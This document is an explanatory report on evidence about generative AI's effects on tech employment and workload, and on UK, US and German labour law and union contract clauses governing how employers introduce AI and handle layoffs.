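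Companies seem to expect more from AI than it has delivered so far. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 French firms early in 2026, and 67% of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI. Only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains, according to Genre and Parpais (2026). Yet firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. If employers elsewhere think the same way, some are probably holding back on hiring before they have seen gains from the tools, which is the second explanation. However, a euro-area survey by the Banque de France (2026) found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services expected faster employment growth.

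### Whether AI makes the work heavier

Programmers who finish tasks sooner may not work shorter hours, because their managers may give them more tasks or they may take over the duties of colleagues whose jobs have disappeared. Studies of speed can therefore show whether AI saves time, but they are only indirect evidence about workload.

The largest field experiments found that AI assistants increased software developers' output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave a random selection of them an AI assistant that suggests lines of code. Those using it completed about 26% more tasks a week, although the estimate is imprecise, and less experienced developers gained more.

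Experienced developers working on code they know well may gain less from AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for years. They brought 246 of their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed they had been 20% faster.

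The result supports Freedman's complaint that Google makes staff use tools that do not work, at least for the tools of early 2025, which are now well out of date. In February 2026 METR reported a larger follow-up in which developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though either result could be due to chance. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers by then declined to do some tasks without AI and so kept those tasks out of the experiment. An engineer making Freedman's complaint today would need newer evidence, or examples from their own team.

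The first experiment also shows why neither side should rely on impressions of how much time AI saves. A manager who raises targets based on developers' own estimates could be giving them more work when AI hasn't saved them any time.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) covered a wider range of jobs, linking Danish government records to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development. Users saved only about 3% of their working time on average, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on recorded hours or pay by the end of 2024. But recorded hours can miss unpaid evening work, and they do not measure how hard people work.

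Ranganathan and Ye (2026) spent two days a week for eight months observing staff at a US technology company with about 200 employees, and held more than 40 interviews. Their Harvard Business Review article, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reports that people worked faster, took on tasks that used to belong to others and let work spread into breaks and evenings. Engineers spent extra time checking and correcting code that colleagues in other roles had produced with AI.

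The company had not ordered anyone to use AI, and many employees took on extra work because AI made it feel possible. The pressure therefore did not come only from managers, which complicates the grievance a little. But staff at Meta and Google who feel pressed to use AI have less choice. The study's main weakness is that it covers one fairly small company with no comparison group, so it shows how AI can intensify work but not how often it does.

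A much larger survey found no such harm. Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. About 90% used AI, and more than 80% thought it had made them more productive. Those who relied on it more reported neither more nor less burnout. Google has an interest in the results because it sells AI tools, but finding no reduction in burnout does little to help it sell them. AI may have relieved some people and overloaded others, with the two effects cancelling out in the average.

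Layoffs can also make work heavier even without AI. If a company cuts a tenth of its staff and keeps all its projects, each remaining person has 11% more to do. A tool that saves everyone 3% of their time, as in Denmark, would reduce this to about 8%. To leave workloads unchanged, AI would have to save a tenth of the work. Coding tools may well manage that in some teams, and a company can also drop projects. But if a company cuts staff before it has seen the savings, the people who stay risk having to do the extra work. Fear of a poor rating, which Nobel Barakat described at Google, can also lengthen the working day, and better software would not remove that fear.

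### What tech workers told surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers in 2025. Of those who answered a question about whether AI threatened their job, 64% did not see it as a threat, down from 68% the year before. Frustration with AI tools was more common than fear of losing work, with 66% complaining of AI answers that were almost right and 45% saying that debugging AI-written code took more time.

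The respondents chose to fill in a survey on a programming site, and they answered before the 2026 layoffs and before coding agents became as capable as they are now. Fear has quite possibly spread since then. The survey still helps balance interviews with union organisers, because it includes the many developers who had no intention of organising.

### Which grievances have evidence behind them

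The best-supported complaint is that finding another job has become harder, particularly for people early in their careers. Payroll data in the United States and official records in France both show less hiring in occupations exposed to AI, though AI is probably only one of the causes. The French figures also show fewer people leaving their jobs, which means fewer vacancies for everyone else. This fits what Freedman told Bansal about having no other jobs to fall back on.

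The complaint about workload has weaker but still direct support. Nobody has shown that AI generally lengthens the working week, but Ranganathan and Ye observed it making work more intense. A company that lays people off without dropping projects also gives the remaining workers more to do, whether or not the tools help. A union could make this case to Google or Meta without proving anything about AI, by comparing a team's size and workload before and after a layoff.

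The claim that AI has already replaced large numbers of experienced engineers rests mostly on employers' announcements. It could be true of particular teams, and the figures for the programming industry are consistent with some replacement. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers up to June 2026. Meta workers' fear that they are training their own replacements is also about the future.

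Workers still have some reason to be afraid. French employers expect AI to reduce employment somewhat, and the tools are improving quickly. Workers who wait for statistical proof may get it only after they have lost their jobs. That is a good reason to agree on severance and notice early, but a weaker one for telling colleagues that AI caused the last round of layoffs.

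## What the law makes an employer bargain over

A union can ask for better severance without proving that AI caused a layoff, but the employer can refuse to discuss severance unless the law or an agreement requires it. In Britain, a union that wins compulsory recognition can make an employer bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, which leaves out much of what staff at Meta and DeepMind object to. US law requires bargaining over more working conditions. In Germany, elected works councils can delay some workplace technology until the employer reaches an agreement with them.

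### How a British union gets compulsory recognition

The union first sends the employer a formal written request that describes the bargaining unit and cites the recognition rules in a 1992 trade union law. The employer must answer within 10 working days. If it refuses or does not answer, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). If it offers to negotiate, as Google did in May, the two sides have another 20 working days for talks. The CAC's *Statutory Recognition* sets out these steps for applications made since 30 October 2026.

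The DeepMind unions had little choice about going to Acas, even though John Chadfield thought the first meeting was a waste of time. A union cannot apply to the CAC if the employer proposes help from Acas and the union rejects the proposal or doesn't answer within 10 working days. An employer can postpone an application by about a month by offering talks, even if it doesn't want an agreement.

The CAC accepts applications only from independent unions, and only against employers with at least 21 workers. At least 10% of the bargaining unit must belong to the union. To allow the CAC to check this, the employer must send it a list of workers within five working days. Neither side sees the names the other submits. People hired after the application do not count towards the size of the unit, according to Thompsons' *Trade union rights*, a guide from a law firm that acts for unions. This stops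 an employer from reducing the union's share of the unit by recruiting.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 has made several parts of this process easier for unions.

| Rule | Before | Now | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support shown when applying | The union had to show that most of the unit would probably favour recognition | No such requirement | 6 April 2026 |
| Votes needed in a ballot | A majority of those voting, and at least 40% of the whole unit | A majority of those voting | 6 April 2026 |
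| Members needed to apply | 10% of the unit | Still 10%, though the government can set any figure from 2% to 10% | No date yet |
| Complaints about unfair practices | The practice had to have changed, or been likely to change, how someone voted | The union or employer need not show any effect on votes | Applications from 30 October 2026 |
| Access to workplaces | No general right | Unions can seek access through a formal process | 30 October 2026 |

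The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms the two April changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke advises that the 10% test will stay until the government has consulted on a new figure and made regulations. Some published summaries wrongly imply that the threshold has already fallen to 2%.

The first change also means that the reason Unite gave Google staff for signing its petition no longer applies. A union applying today does not have to show the CAC that a majority supports it, although a petition is still a good way to find out whether the union would win a ballot.

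### What 500 members could do at Meta

The London worker who started the drive at Meta told colleagues that 500 sign-ups would be enough to win recognition. In a bargaining unit of 5,000 workers, 500 members would only just meet the 10% threshold for applying. If one of them had let their membership lapse, the union would fall below 10% and the Central Arbitration Committee would have to reject its application.

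If the application were accepted, the union would still need more than 2,500 members to have a chance of recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it would need a majority of the votes in a ballot, which its 500 members could win alone only if fewer than 500 people voted against. At Rockstar's 93.2% turnout, 4,660 people would vote and the union would need 2,331 votes. Lowering the entry test to 2% would let a union apply with 100 members, but it would still have to win the ballot.

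Applying early is also risky because, once the CAC has accepted an application, the union cannot make another for the same or much the same group for three years, even if it withdraws. This bar does not apply if the application fails the entry test. Given the risk, UTAW would be wise to recruit well beyond 500 before it applies.

Prospect's arrival at Meta creates another difficulty, because if Prospect and UTAW each had 500 members there and applied separately, the CAC would have to reject both. It cannot choose between unions that each meet the membership test in overlapping units, and units overlap if they share even one worker. The unions could avoid this by applying jointly and showing that they would cooperate, as Unite and the CWU have said they want to do at DeepMind.

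An employer could also shut one union out by voluntarily recognising the other. An existing recognition agreement that covers even one worker in the proposed unit is usually enough to block another union's application. Since April, an employer that receives a request from an independent union can no longer block it by quickly signing a deal with a non-independent one, according to the government guide *Trade union requirements*. But Prospect is independent, so recognising Prospect could still block UTAW. There is no sign that Meta or Google plans such a deal, and an access agreement does not count as recognition.

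### The dispute over Wikimedia's managers

After accepting an application, the CAC gives the two sides 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the committee decides. It considers both sides' views, where people work, existing bargaining arrangements and the risk of splitting staff into many small groups. Above all, the unit must be compatible with effective management.

A bargaining unit can be a very small part of a company. Pinsent Masons' *Small group of Lidl warehouse workers was valid 'bargaining unit'* reports that the Court of Appeal upheld a unit of workers at one Lidl warehouse who made up only 1.2% of the supermarket's UK workforce. After that ruling, Google would have found it hard to argue that DeepMind's London office was too small to be its own unit, but DeepMind says it and the unions have agreed on the unit.

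The Wikimedia Foundation's staff in Britain have had more trouble. Their formal employer is a company called Safeguard Global, so the union had to seek recognition from Safeguard rather than the foundation. The CAC had already refused to let workers employed by a contractor, Cordant Security, force the University of London to bargain with them. As theHRDIRECTOR's *CAC rejects claim that contract workers are entitled to bargain collectively* explains, the workers had no contract with the university, and it made no difference whether the university largely determined their terms. The same rule would probably prevent contractors' staff at Google's British offices from making Google bargain.

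On 24 June the union asked Safeguard to recognise it for all the foundation's UK staff. Safeguard asked to negotiate on 7 July, and the first meeting took place on 31 July with an Acas mediator. The union applied to the CAC on 6 August. According to the union, Safeguard did not propose excluding all managers, legal counsel and human resources staff until 18 August, when it argued that they would have a conflict of interest. Two days later the CAC confirmed that the union had enough members in its proposed unit.

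Safeguard later told staff that the CWU had preferred to end the voluntary talks. Wiki Workers United called this misleading and said Safeguard had asked for only two negotiating meetings, both about narrowing the unit. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Future CAC Hearings* listed an online hearing for 29 October, and the committee was due to decide by 20 November.

The employer's worry is reasonable for someone who helps prepare its pay offers, since that person would know its negotiating position and also belong to the group it is negotiating with. It is less reasonable for a manager who supervises a few colleagues and has no part in setting pay. The union says the foundation does not determine employment conditions in the way Safeguard suggests, and that managers should help shape the terms they will work under. Excluding only the staff who prepare for bargaining would address most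 of the employer's worry.

The dispute is probably a greater risk to the excluded staff than to the union. UTAW said in June that a "substantial majority" of the foundation's UK staff were members, so it should win whichever unit the CAC chooses. A union with less support would be at greater risk, because the CAC repeats the membership test if the final unit differs from the one the union proposed. A union with 120 members in a group of 1,200 would fail if the unit grew by one non-member.

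Other tech employers have argued over reporting lines instead of seniority. In the Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining unit decision*, an employer wanted to keep its security analysts and engineers in the unit but remove technical account managers and threat intelligence staff, who reported to other parts of the organisation. AI companies that reorganise often could face this dispute repeatedly. But an employer gains little by withholding information. In the committee's *Recognition decision*, the employer did not give the union the required information on time in 2025, and the panel moved straight to a hearing on the unit.

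The process was much faster for the foundation's US staff. Their union petitioned the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections, on 28 July. The result was in by 3 September, with 158 votes for the union and 14 against among 213 eligible staff, according to the NLRB's *Wikimedia Foundation, Inc* (2026). That was 37 days after the petition, while the British staff waited 127 days from their first letter to a hearing on who was in the unit. US law also excludes supervisors from its bargaining rights, so the two sides could dispute who was a supervisor but not whether supervisors belonged in the unit.

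### Winning the ballot

If more than half of the unit belongs to the union, the CAC can declare it recognised without a vote. It may still hold a ballot if it thinks this would help relations at work, or if there is evidence that many members do not want the union to bargain for them or doubt about why some people joined. In all other cases there has to be a vote. According to the official guide *Ballot on union recognition*, an independent body runs the vote, usually within 20 working days of its appointment, and the union and employer split the cost equally.

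If DeepMind's bargaining unit had 1,200 people, 600 of them voted, and 301 voted for the union, the union would now win. Under the rule that applied until April, it would have lost, because it would also have needed the votes of 40% of the unit. That is 480 people, or 80% of those voting.

| People voting, out of 1,200 | Votes needed now | Votes needed before 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 151 | 480, so the union could not win |
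| 600 | 301 | 480 |
| 960 | 481 | 481 |
| 1,200 | 601 | 601 |

The old rule made a difference only when fewer than four in five people voted. In those ballots, not voting could defeat the union as effectively as voting against it, so an employer could benefit from a quiet campaign. The unions wrote to Google in May, so the new rule covers any application that followed.

The old rule is defensible, because 301 people are only a quarter of the workforce and the union would bargain for everyone. But nobody knows what the other 600 wanted, and counting them all as opponents was no more accurate than ignoring them. The DeepMind organisers have a good reason to aim for a high turnout anyway, because a union with the active support of a quarter of the office would have the legal right to bargain but little bargaining power.

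The law also limits how each side can campaign. After the CAC accepts an application, neither side may threaten people, pay them for their votes or pressure them to reveal how they will vote. If an employer disobeys an order to remedy a breach of these rules, the CAC can declare the union recognised without a ballot. The union has five working days after acceptance to ask for meetings with staff under the recognition procedure, and cannot ask later in the case. It can also pay an independent person to send its material to everyone in the bargaining unit.

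If the union loses a statutory ballot, it cannot apply again for three years. A defeat at DeepMind this winter would rule out another application until the winter of 2029, by which time AI might have changed the researchers' jobs a great deal. Google could still recognise the union voluntarily in the meantime.

### Pay, hours and holidays

A union that wins recognition normally sets up a joint negotiating committee with the employer, according to *Trade union recognition* by the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). If the two sides cannot agree on how to bargain, the CAC imposes a procedure, which a court can enforce. The employer then has to follow it but can still reject the union's proposals.

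DeepMind is right that this duty does not cover military contracts or the choice of projects, because a decision to sell Gemini to the Pentagon is not about researchers' pay, hours or holidays.

Google and the union can still agree to bargain over other matters, even after the CAC has ordered recognition. Staff can therefore negotiate about weapons or surveillance, but only with the company's consent. DeepMind would be going too far if it meant that they never can.

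The right to refuse work on moral grounds would be the easiest of the staff's demands to include in a voluntary agreement, because British collective agreements can already cover how an employer allocates work and disciplines people. Better protection for whistleblowers is also partly about discipline. An independent ethics body would be a bigger step, and ending a military contract would require Google to share control over whom it does business with. The unions might therefore do best to start with the right to refuse, even if it would change the military's use of AI least.

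The three compulsory subjects fit the grievances at Meta only a little better. Longer working days count as hours, but monitoring, performance ratings and the choice of AI tools mostly fall outside all three. Stan reports that Prospect wants recognition at Google to give it a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI. Compulsory recognition would cover pay and probably some aspects of flexible working, but Prospect would need a voluntary agreement to get a say over AI.

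Training is a partial exception, because the employer has to consult the union about it when the CAC imposes a bargaining procedure. Engineers could use this to ask for time to learn new coding tools, or for retraining before their jobs disappear. The employer would have to listen, but it would not have to bargain over whether to buy the tools.

A recognised union can also trade one subject for another, for example by accepting a smaller pay rise in return for limits on monitoring. The employer must now meet the union, though it can still reject the offer. Such trades are perhaps the main way narrow bargaining rights could help with AI.

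Strikes could press a company to negotiate over more subjects, but British law also limits strikes. It protects strikers only when their dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, the allocation of work or discipline. DeepMind researchers who went on strike purely to end the Pentagon agreement could well be unprotected, but they would more likely be protected if they went on strike over being assigned to military projects. Protection against unfair dismissal used to end after 12 weeks of a lawful strike, but it has had no time limit since 18 February 2026.

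### Consultation on redundancies

Employers have separate duties when they plan large layoffs, whether or not they recognise a union. A British employer that proposes at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must consult staff representatives for at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if it proposes 100 or more. It must consult the union if it recognises one for the affected workers, and otherwise representatives elected by the staff.

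For example, if Meta proposed to cut 500 jobs at one site, a tenth of its 5,000 British staff, it would have to consult on the cuts for at least 45 days. The discussion must cover ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and soften their effects. The employer must also give its reasons in writing and explain how it will choose whom to dismiss. Representatives could therefore question a company's claim that it is laying people off "because of AI", and ask whether software played any part in the selection.

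The employer must consult with a view to reaching agreement, but it can go ahead with the layoffs if there is none. If it skips the process, a tribunal can award each affected worker up to 180 days' pay, up from a maximum of 90 days before April 2026. A union that wants to prevent layoffs, or win severance well above the legal minimum, still has to negotiate for it. Recognition helps mostly because workers are then represented by experienced union officials instead of colleagues elected in a hurry.

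Staff worried about AI have another right to consultation, which they can use before any layoffs are planned. If at least 2% of a company's employees request it, with a minimum of 15 people, the employer normally has to negotiate an arrangement for informing and consulting its staff. At Meta in Britain, this would take 100 people. If no agreement follows, the default rules require the employer to consult on decisions likely to cause substantial changes in how work is organised, which could include a wide rollout of AI agents. This right addresses workers' grievances about AI more directly than the right to negotiate holidays does, and it requires far fewer people, though most union campaigners regard consultation as a poor substitute for bargaining.

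### The right to enter the workplace

Since 30 October 2026, a union has been able to ask a British employer for access to its staff without first seeking recognition. The union can meet staff in person or contact them digitally, which is useful where engineers often work from home. It can request access to recruit members, support them or help collective bargaining, but not to organise industrial action, according to Stone King's *Trade unions*. If the employer does not agree, the union can go to the CAC. An employer that keeps refusing risks a fine of up to £500,000.

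Prospect, which already had members at Meta, reached its agreement with the company about five weeks before the right took effect. According to *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta* (Kelly, 2026), Meta said that the agreement followed discussions begun earlier in the year and that employees who wanted to know more about membership now had "a straightforward way to do so". The Google agreement came on 2 November, the first working day after the right took effect.

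The new law was probably a major reason for both deals, since either company could otherwise soon have faced a formal request. A company that agrees early can help choose when and where meetings happen, rather than have the CAC decide. The fine is trivial for companies of this size, but a public dispute over whether staff may talk to a union would be embarrassing.

How much the agreements matter will depend on recruitment. To apply to represent everyone at Google in Britain, Prospect would need about 700 members there, and it would need about 500 to do the same at Meta. If Unite and the CWU won recognition at DeepMind, Prospect would have to leave the workers covered by that recognition out of its own unit at Google.

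### Bargaining over AI in the United States

In the US, the National Labor Relations Act requires private-sector employers to negotiate in good faith with a recognised union about wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. The two sides may discuss other matters, but neither can insist on them. The employer does not have to accept the union's terms, and if talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can usually impose its final offer on a mandatory subject.

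Meta would very likely have to bargain over its recording software if it had a recognised union in the United States. In 1997 the NLRB held that an employer had to bargain before installing hidden cameras at work, and software that records keystrokes and screenshots is at least as intrusive. Meta has no such union, so its staff had to rely on flyers and a petition. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who protest together over working conditions even without a union, but it does not require the employer to negotiate with them.

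The law on layoffs is less settled. American lawyers distinguish bargaining over a decision, such as whether to replace a team with software, from bargaining over its effects, such as severance. An employer nearly always has to bargain over the effects of a layoff. But a union that can bargain only over effects starts after the employer has decided on the layoff, and it has less to offer in return for concessions.

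Two Supreme Court rulings largely determine whether a union can bargain over the decision as well. In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers to save on labour costs. The Court ruled that the manufacturer should have bargained first, because the same work continued in the same plant and the union might have been able to offer savings.

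In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning and maintenance company ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over the fee the home paid, and dismissed its employees there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over the decision to close that part of its business, only over its effects. The union had no control over the fee, so it could have done little about the reason for the closure.

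Layoffs linked to AI could resemble either case. If a company gives a support team's existing work to an AI agent because the agent is cheaper, the agent is much like Fibreboard's contractor. If it closes a product and puts the money into AI research, it is changing its business, as in *First National Maintenance*. Meta's May layoffs seem to combine both. Zuckerberg's claim that one person could do the work of a team is about labour costs, while the transfer of 7,000 people to AI teams suggests a change of direction.

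The NLRB does not appear to have ruled yet on which precedent applies when AI leads to layoffs. Before 1981 it required employers to bargain over automating printing work. In a later case that also helps unions somewhat, cinema projectionists lost their jobs years after the machines that supposedly made them unnecessary had arrived, and a federal appeals court concluded that the employer had simply wanted to cut labour costs. But unions have to infer an employer's motives, so a company with good lawyers will describe its layoffs as a new strategy. Some unions have also withdrawn novel cases for fear that President Trump's appointees to the board would set an unfavourable precedent.

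A clearer test would help both sides. Under one proposal, if AI directly caused the layoffs, the law would presume that the employer used it to save labour unless the employer showed otherwise. This would be easier to apply than a test of motive, though the employment studies suggest that even causation can be hard to prove. A union can settle the matter in advance by negotiating a contract that explicitly requires bargaining over new technology, but a broad management-rights clause may waive that duty.

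DeepMind's organisers would not get what they want under US law either. The Supreme Court treated choices about products and finance as too distant from the employment relationship to require bargaining, and the choice of military customers is very similar. A union at Google in California could still propose limits on military contracts, but Google could decline to discuss them.

### Works councils in Germany

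German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, without first winning union recognition. The employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that monitors behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to technology capable of monitoring people, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board makes a binding decision.

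Under this rule, Meta would have needed an agreement or a ruling before it switched on its recording software in a German office with a works council, even with Zuckerberg's assurance that the recordings were not for surveillance. Staff in the United States got pauses and exemptions only after the recording had started.

The right has limits. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser, because the company could not see the data and so could not use it to monitor them. An employer must also inform the council about plans to use AI in work processes, and the council can call in an expert at the employer's expense, but these rights do not give it a veto over AI in general. The council cannot forbid layoffs either, but in most companies with more than 20 employees it can obtain a binding plan to compensate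 people for large job cuts, which is close to the guaranteed severance that the Google petition asks for.

A works council has no power to choose the company's customers. DeepMind's staff could use one to delay software that tracked their work, but not to end a contract with the Pentagon.

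## Whether contract terms on AI hold

American unions are writing AI terms into their contracts without waiting for the labour board to decide when AI layoffs require bargaining. A contract can require more of an employer than the law does. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the CWA's union for journalists, told Axios that the guild has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Most presumably cover newsrooms rather than software teams, but they are a useful guide to what a union at Google or Meta might win.

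An AI clause is a term in a union contract that limits or sets conditions on the employer's use of AI. The simplest way to judge one is to ask what the employer could still do while obeying it.

| Type of clause | What the employer must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Tell the union before introducing a tool | Introduce it when the notice period ends |
| Consultation | Discuss the tool and hear objections | Go ahead without agreement |
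| Bargaining | Negotiate in good faith before using the tool | Usually go ahead if talks reach a genuine deadlock |
| Limits on monitoring | Stop collecting or using certain data about staff | Use AI for everything else |
| Human review | Have a person check what the AI produces | Employ fewer people to check than it employed to do the work |
| Retraining | Teach staff new tools or new jobs | Cut posts if it has no new jobs to offer |
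| Severance | Pay people who lose their jobs | Lay off anyone it is willing to pay for |
| Ban on replacement | Keep AI from taking over the protected work | Cut posts for other reasons, or leave vacancies unfilled |

### Weak clauses and strong ones

A badly worded clause can leave a union worse off than no clause. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for one of the university's union contracts, entitles Harvard to use AI "in its sole discretion". The union could raise concerns in a joint committee, and Harvard would bargain over the effects of AI only as far as federal law already requires. In return, the union would withdraw the AI language it had proposed. The memo is unsigned, so it may have been only an offer. A union that accepted it might waive any right it has under US law to bargain before AI replaces its members.

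Journalists at the US news site Politico ratified a much stronger contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. If it uses AI in newsgathering, it must also follow its own ethical standards and provide human oversight.

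Engineers who copied this clause would soon have to argue about what counts as a new tool. Coding assistants change often, and a manager could call a far more capable model an update to software the staff already used. The union would want the notice period to cover major upgrades too.

A clause requiring human review protects the quality of the work better than it protects jobs, because a company may need fewer engineers to check code than to write it. The clause could also add to the workload, as checking colleagues' AI-written code did at the company Ranganathan and Ye observed.

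Limits on monitoring are easier to enforce, because an employer is either recording keystrokes or it isn't. Accenture's help-page staff won a ban of this kind. But such a ban might not stop a company from training an AI agent on the code and documents its staff produce, so it would address only part of what Meta's employees feared.

The contract at ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by Microsoft, requires that AI support workers and not replace them, Axios reports. Management must also notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools. The CWA had sought privacy protections and training before employers introduced AI, and it won part of this in its spring 2025 agreements with Microsoft.

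The difficulty with ZeniMax's clause is the word "replace". If a tool lets six people do the work of eight, and Microsoft leaves two vacancies unfilled, nobody can point to a person AI replaced. Microsoft could also make cuts for reasons unrelated to AI. Its unionised Xbox workers still faced mass layoffs in 2026, although that does not show the company broke any AI clause.

Unions outside tech have won firmer prohibitions. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents American dockworkers, has a contract that bans fully automated technology, though the wording appears to allow machines that need one operator instead of several. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, negotiated a rule against replacing an actor with an AI replica without the actor's consent. That rule works because a replica is recognisably a copy of one person. A coding model learns from the work of many programmers,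 so an engineer would find it much harder to claim a similar right.

The Culinary Union, which represents hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas, focused on making layoffs more expensive. Its contract increases severance pay and benefits for workers who lose their jobs to technology. Employers must also bargain in good faith over any decision to introduce AI.

But the extra severance is due only if technology caused the layoff, which even economists with payroll records struggle to establish. A hotel could blame weak bookings instead. The Google petition avoids this problem by asking for the same minimum severance for everyone the company lays off, whatever the reason.

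### The University of California contract

UPTE's contract is the closest existing model for tech workers because it covers thousands of IT staff. *After more than a year, UC reaches contract with UPTE-CWA 9119* (Velasco, 2025) reports that the union reached the agreement in November 2025, after 17 months of bargaining and four strikes in the previous academic year. Members ratified it the same month.

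UPTE's *Learn more about our contract with the University of California* lists raises of at least 8% in 2025, 7% in 2026 and 6% in each of the next two years. Compounded, that is about 30% over four years, though people at the top of their pay scale receive part of it as lump sums. Anyone can check a payslip against figures this precise, so the university would find it hard to break the pay terms unnoticed.

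The terms on AI are much less clear. Belasco wrote of bargaining over the deployment of AI, but UPTE's *Join the TECH UNION at UC* refers more cautiously to bargaining over "working conditions including AI". UPTE lists no AI term in its summary of the contract. AI was also not among the 37 disputed issues that a fact-finding panel considered during the negotiations, according to the panel's *Findings Report and Advisory Recommendations* (2025).

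The union's claim therefore probably rests on the university's general duty to bargain over working conditions. Members can still use that duty to demand talks if AI changes their jobs. But it wouldn't give them a fixed notice period for new AI tools, like the one at Politico, or a promise that AI won't replace them.

UPTE gained more on layoffs. University of California's *Article 13 Layoff and Reduction in Time*, from an earlier contract for the university's healthcare staff, states that managers "may attempt" to avoid layoffs, for example by offering people vacant posts. The new agreement requires the university to go through an "Alternatives to Layoffs" process first, which includes a right to vacant posts. Laid-off employees have preferential rehiring rights at every campus instead of only their own. UPTE also says that layoffs go by seniority and that the university cannot replace employees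 with contractors.

This was more than the panel's neutral chair had advised. He recommended 60 days' notice of layoffs, which the university's nurses already had, and a choice between severance and rehiring rights. He would have left the other layoff terms unchanged, in deference to the university's right to manage its workforce.

The protection against contractors might also apply to AI, but only if an arbitrator accepts that an AI agent doing a team's work is a kind of contractor. Some American legal scholars argue that it is. The university could reply that it has bought software, as it always has. A union negotiating a new contract could settle the point by naming AI in the clause.

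Within months, the layoff terms were in dispute at UCLA, one of the university's campuses. In late June 2026, UCLA laid off 27 people in its digital and technology department, nine of them UPTE members, according to Daily Bruin's *UCLA cuts 27 DTS jobs amid budget deficit* (2026). Belasco said this violated the contract and called on UCLA to rescind the layoffs. One employee recalled that Lucy Avetisyan, the chief information officer, had told staff UCLA considered several alternatives before deciding it had to cut jobs to save money.

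UCLA attributed the layoffs to its finances, not to AI, but they reveal a weakness in the guarantee that would also matter in AI layoffs. Avetisyan said the department had also eliminated several open positions, and a right to move into a vacant post does little for workers if the employer eliminates the vacancies first. The guarantee also covers other departments and campuses, so some of the nine may still have had somewhere to go, but a university that is cutting costs everywhere will have fewer vacancies to offer.

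### Ten posts in a team of 40

Suppose a software company has a support team of 40 people who each earn $3,000 a week, and it wants to introduce an AI tool and cut ten posts. Suppose also that the union's contract combines Politico's terms on notice, bargaining and human oversight, the nurses' 60 days' notice of layoffs, and the University of California's rules on seniority, vacancies and rehiring. The contract also provides severance of two weeks' pay for each year of service.

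On day 1, the company tells the union about the tool. Over the next 60 days, the union requests test results, proposes a small trial and asks the company to promise no layoffs. The company agrees to train everyone and to have a person check the tool's answers to customers, but it refuses to make that promise. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the company can probably go ahead with the tool.

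On day 60 the company switches on the tool and gives notice to the ten people with the shortest service, two years each. Their jobs end on day 120. If the contract let the two notice periods run at the same time, their jobs would end on day 60, so the union should make sure the contract requires the periods to run one after the other.

Three of the ten move into vacant posts elsewhere in the company. The other seven receive four weeks' pay each, or $12,000, which costs the company $84,000. Cutting ten posts saves it $30,000 a week, so it recovers the severance in less than three weeks. Layoffs by seniority lower the cost because the newest staff, who go first, have earned the least severance. Even if the contract guaranteed everyone six months' pay, the company would recover the cost in a little over four months.

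The union has won the ten people four months to look for work, and three of them still have jobs. The others have some money and a right to return if the company hires again. These are real gains for anyone who would otherwise have been laid off without warning.

But the contract has not prevented the company from using the tool or cutting the posts, and it does not protect the 30 people who remain from extra work. If the tool turned out to be useless, each of them would have a third more to do. The tool would have to do a quarter of the team's work just to keep their workload the same.

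The company could also save money by separating the decision to adopt the tool from the decision to cut jobs. It might introduce the tool in January, say truthfully that it had no plans for layoffs, and cut ten posts in October as part of a reorganisation. If the contract gave severance for all layoffs, the seven would still be paid. If it covered only layoffs caused by AI, they might get nothing unless the union could prove the connection. A union could guard against this with a rule that any layoffs in a team within a year of a new AI tool being introduced count as caused by AI, unless the company shows otherwise.

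### Politico and the few tested cases

If an American employer breaks a union contract, the union usually files a grievance, and if managers reject it, an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision. Politico's journalists filed a grievance in August 2024 over two AI products. Live Summaries published AI-written coverage of events such as that summer's Democratic National Convention. Capitol AI Report-Builder produced policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers and cited the journalists' articles.

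NewsGuild reports that the arbitrator ruled against Politico on both. The company had given the union neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain. It had posted the summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing and left factual errors uncorrected. No editor reviewed the reports, which contained "glaring errors". The arbitrator concluded that AI was faster than people but not yet as accurate or reliable.

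This is the winning side's account, but Politico's leaders did not contest the result in public. In a message to staff, published by Ponsford (2025) in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, they said they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They also indicated that they were not giving up on AI, saying the company must adapt quickly and did not "plan on being left behind".

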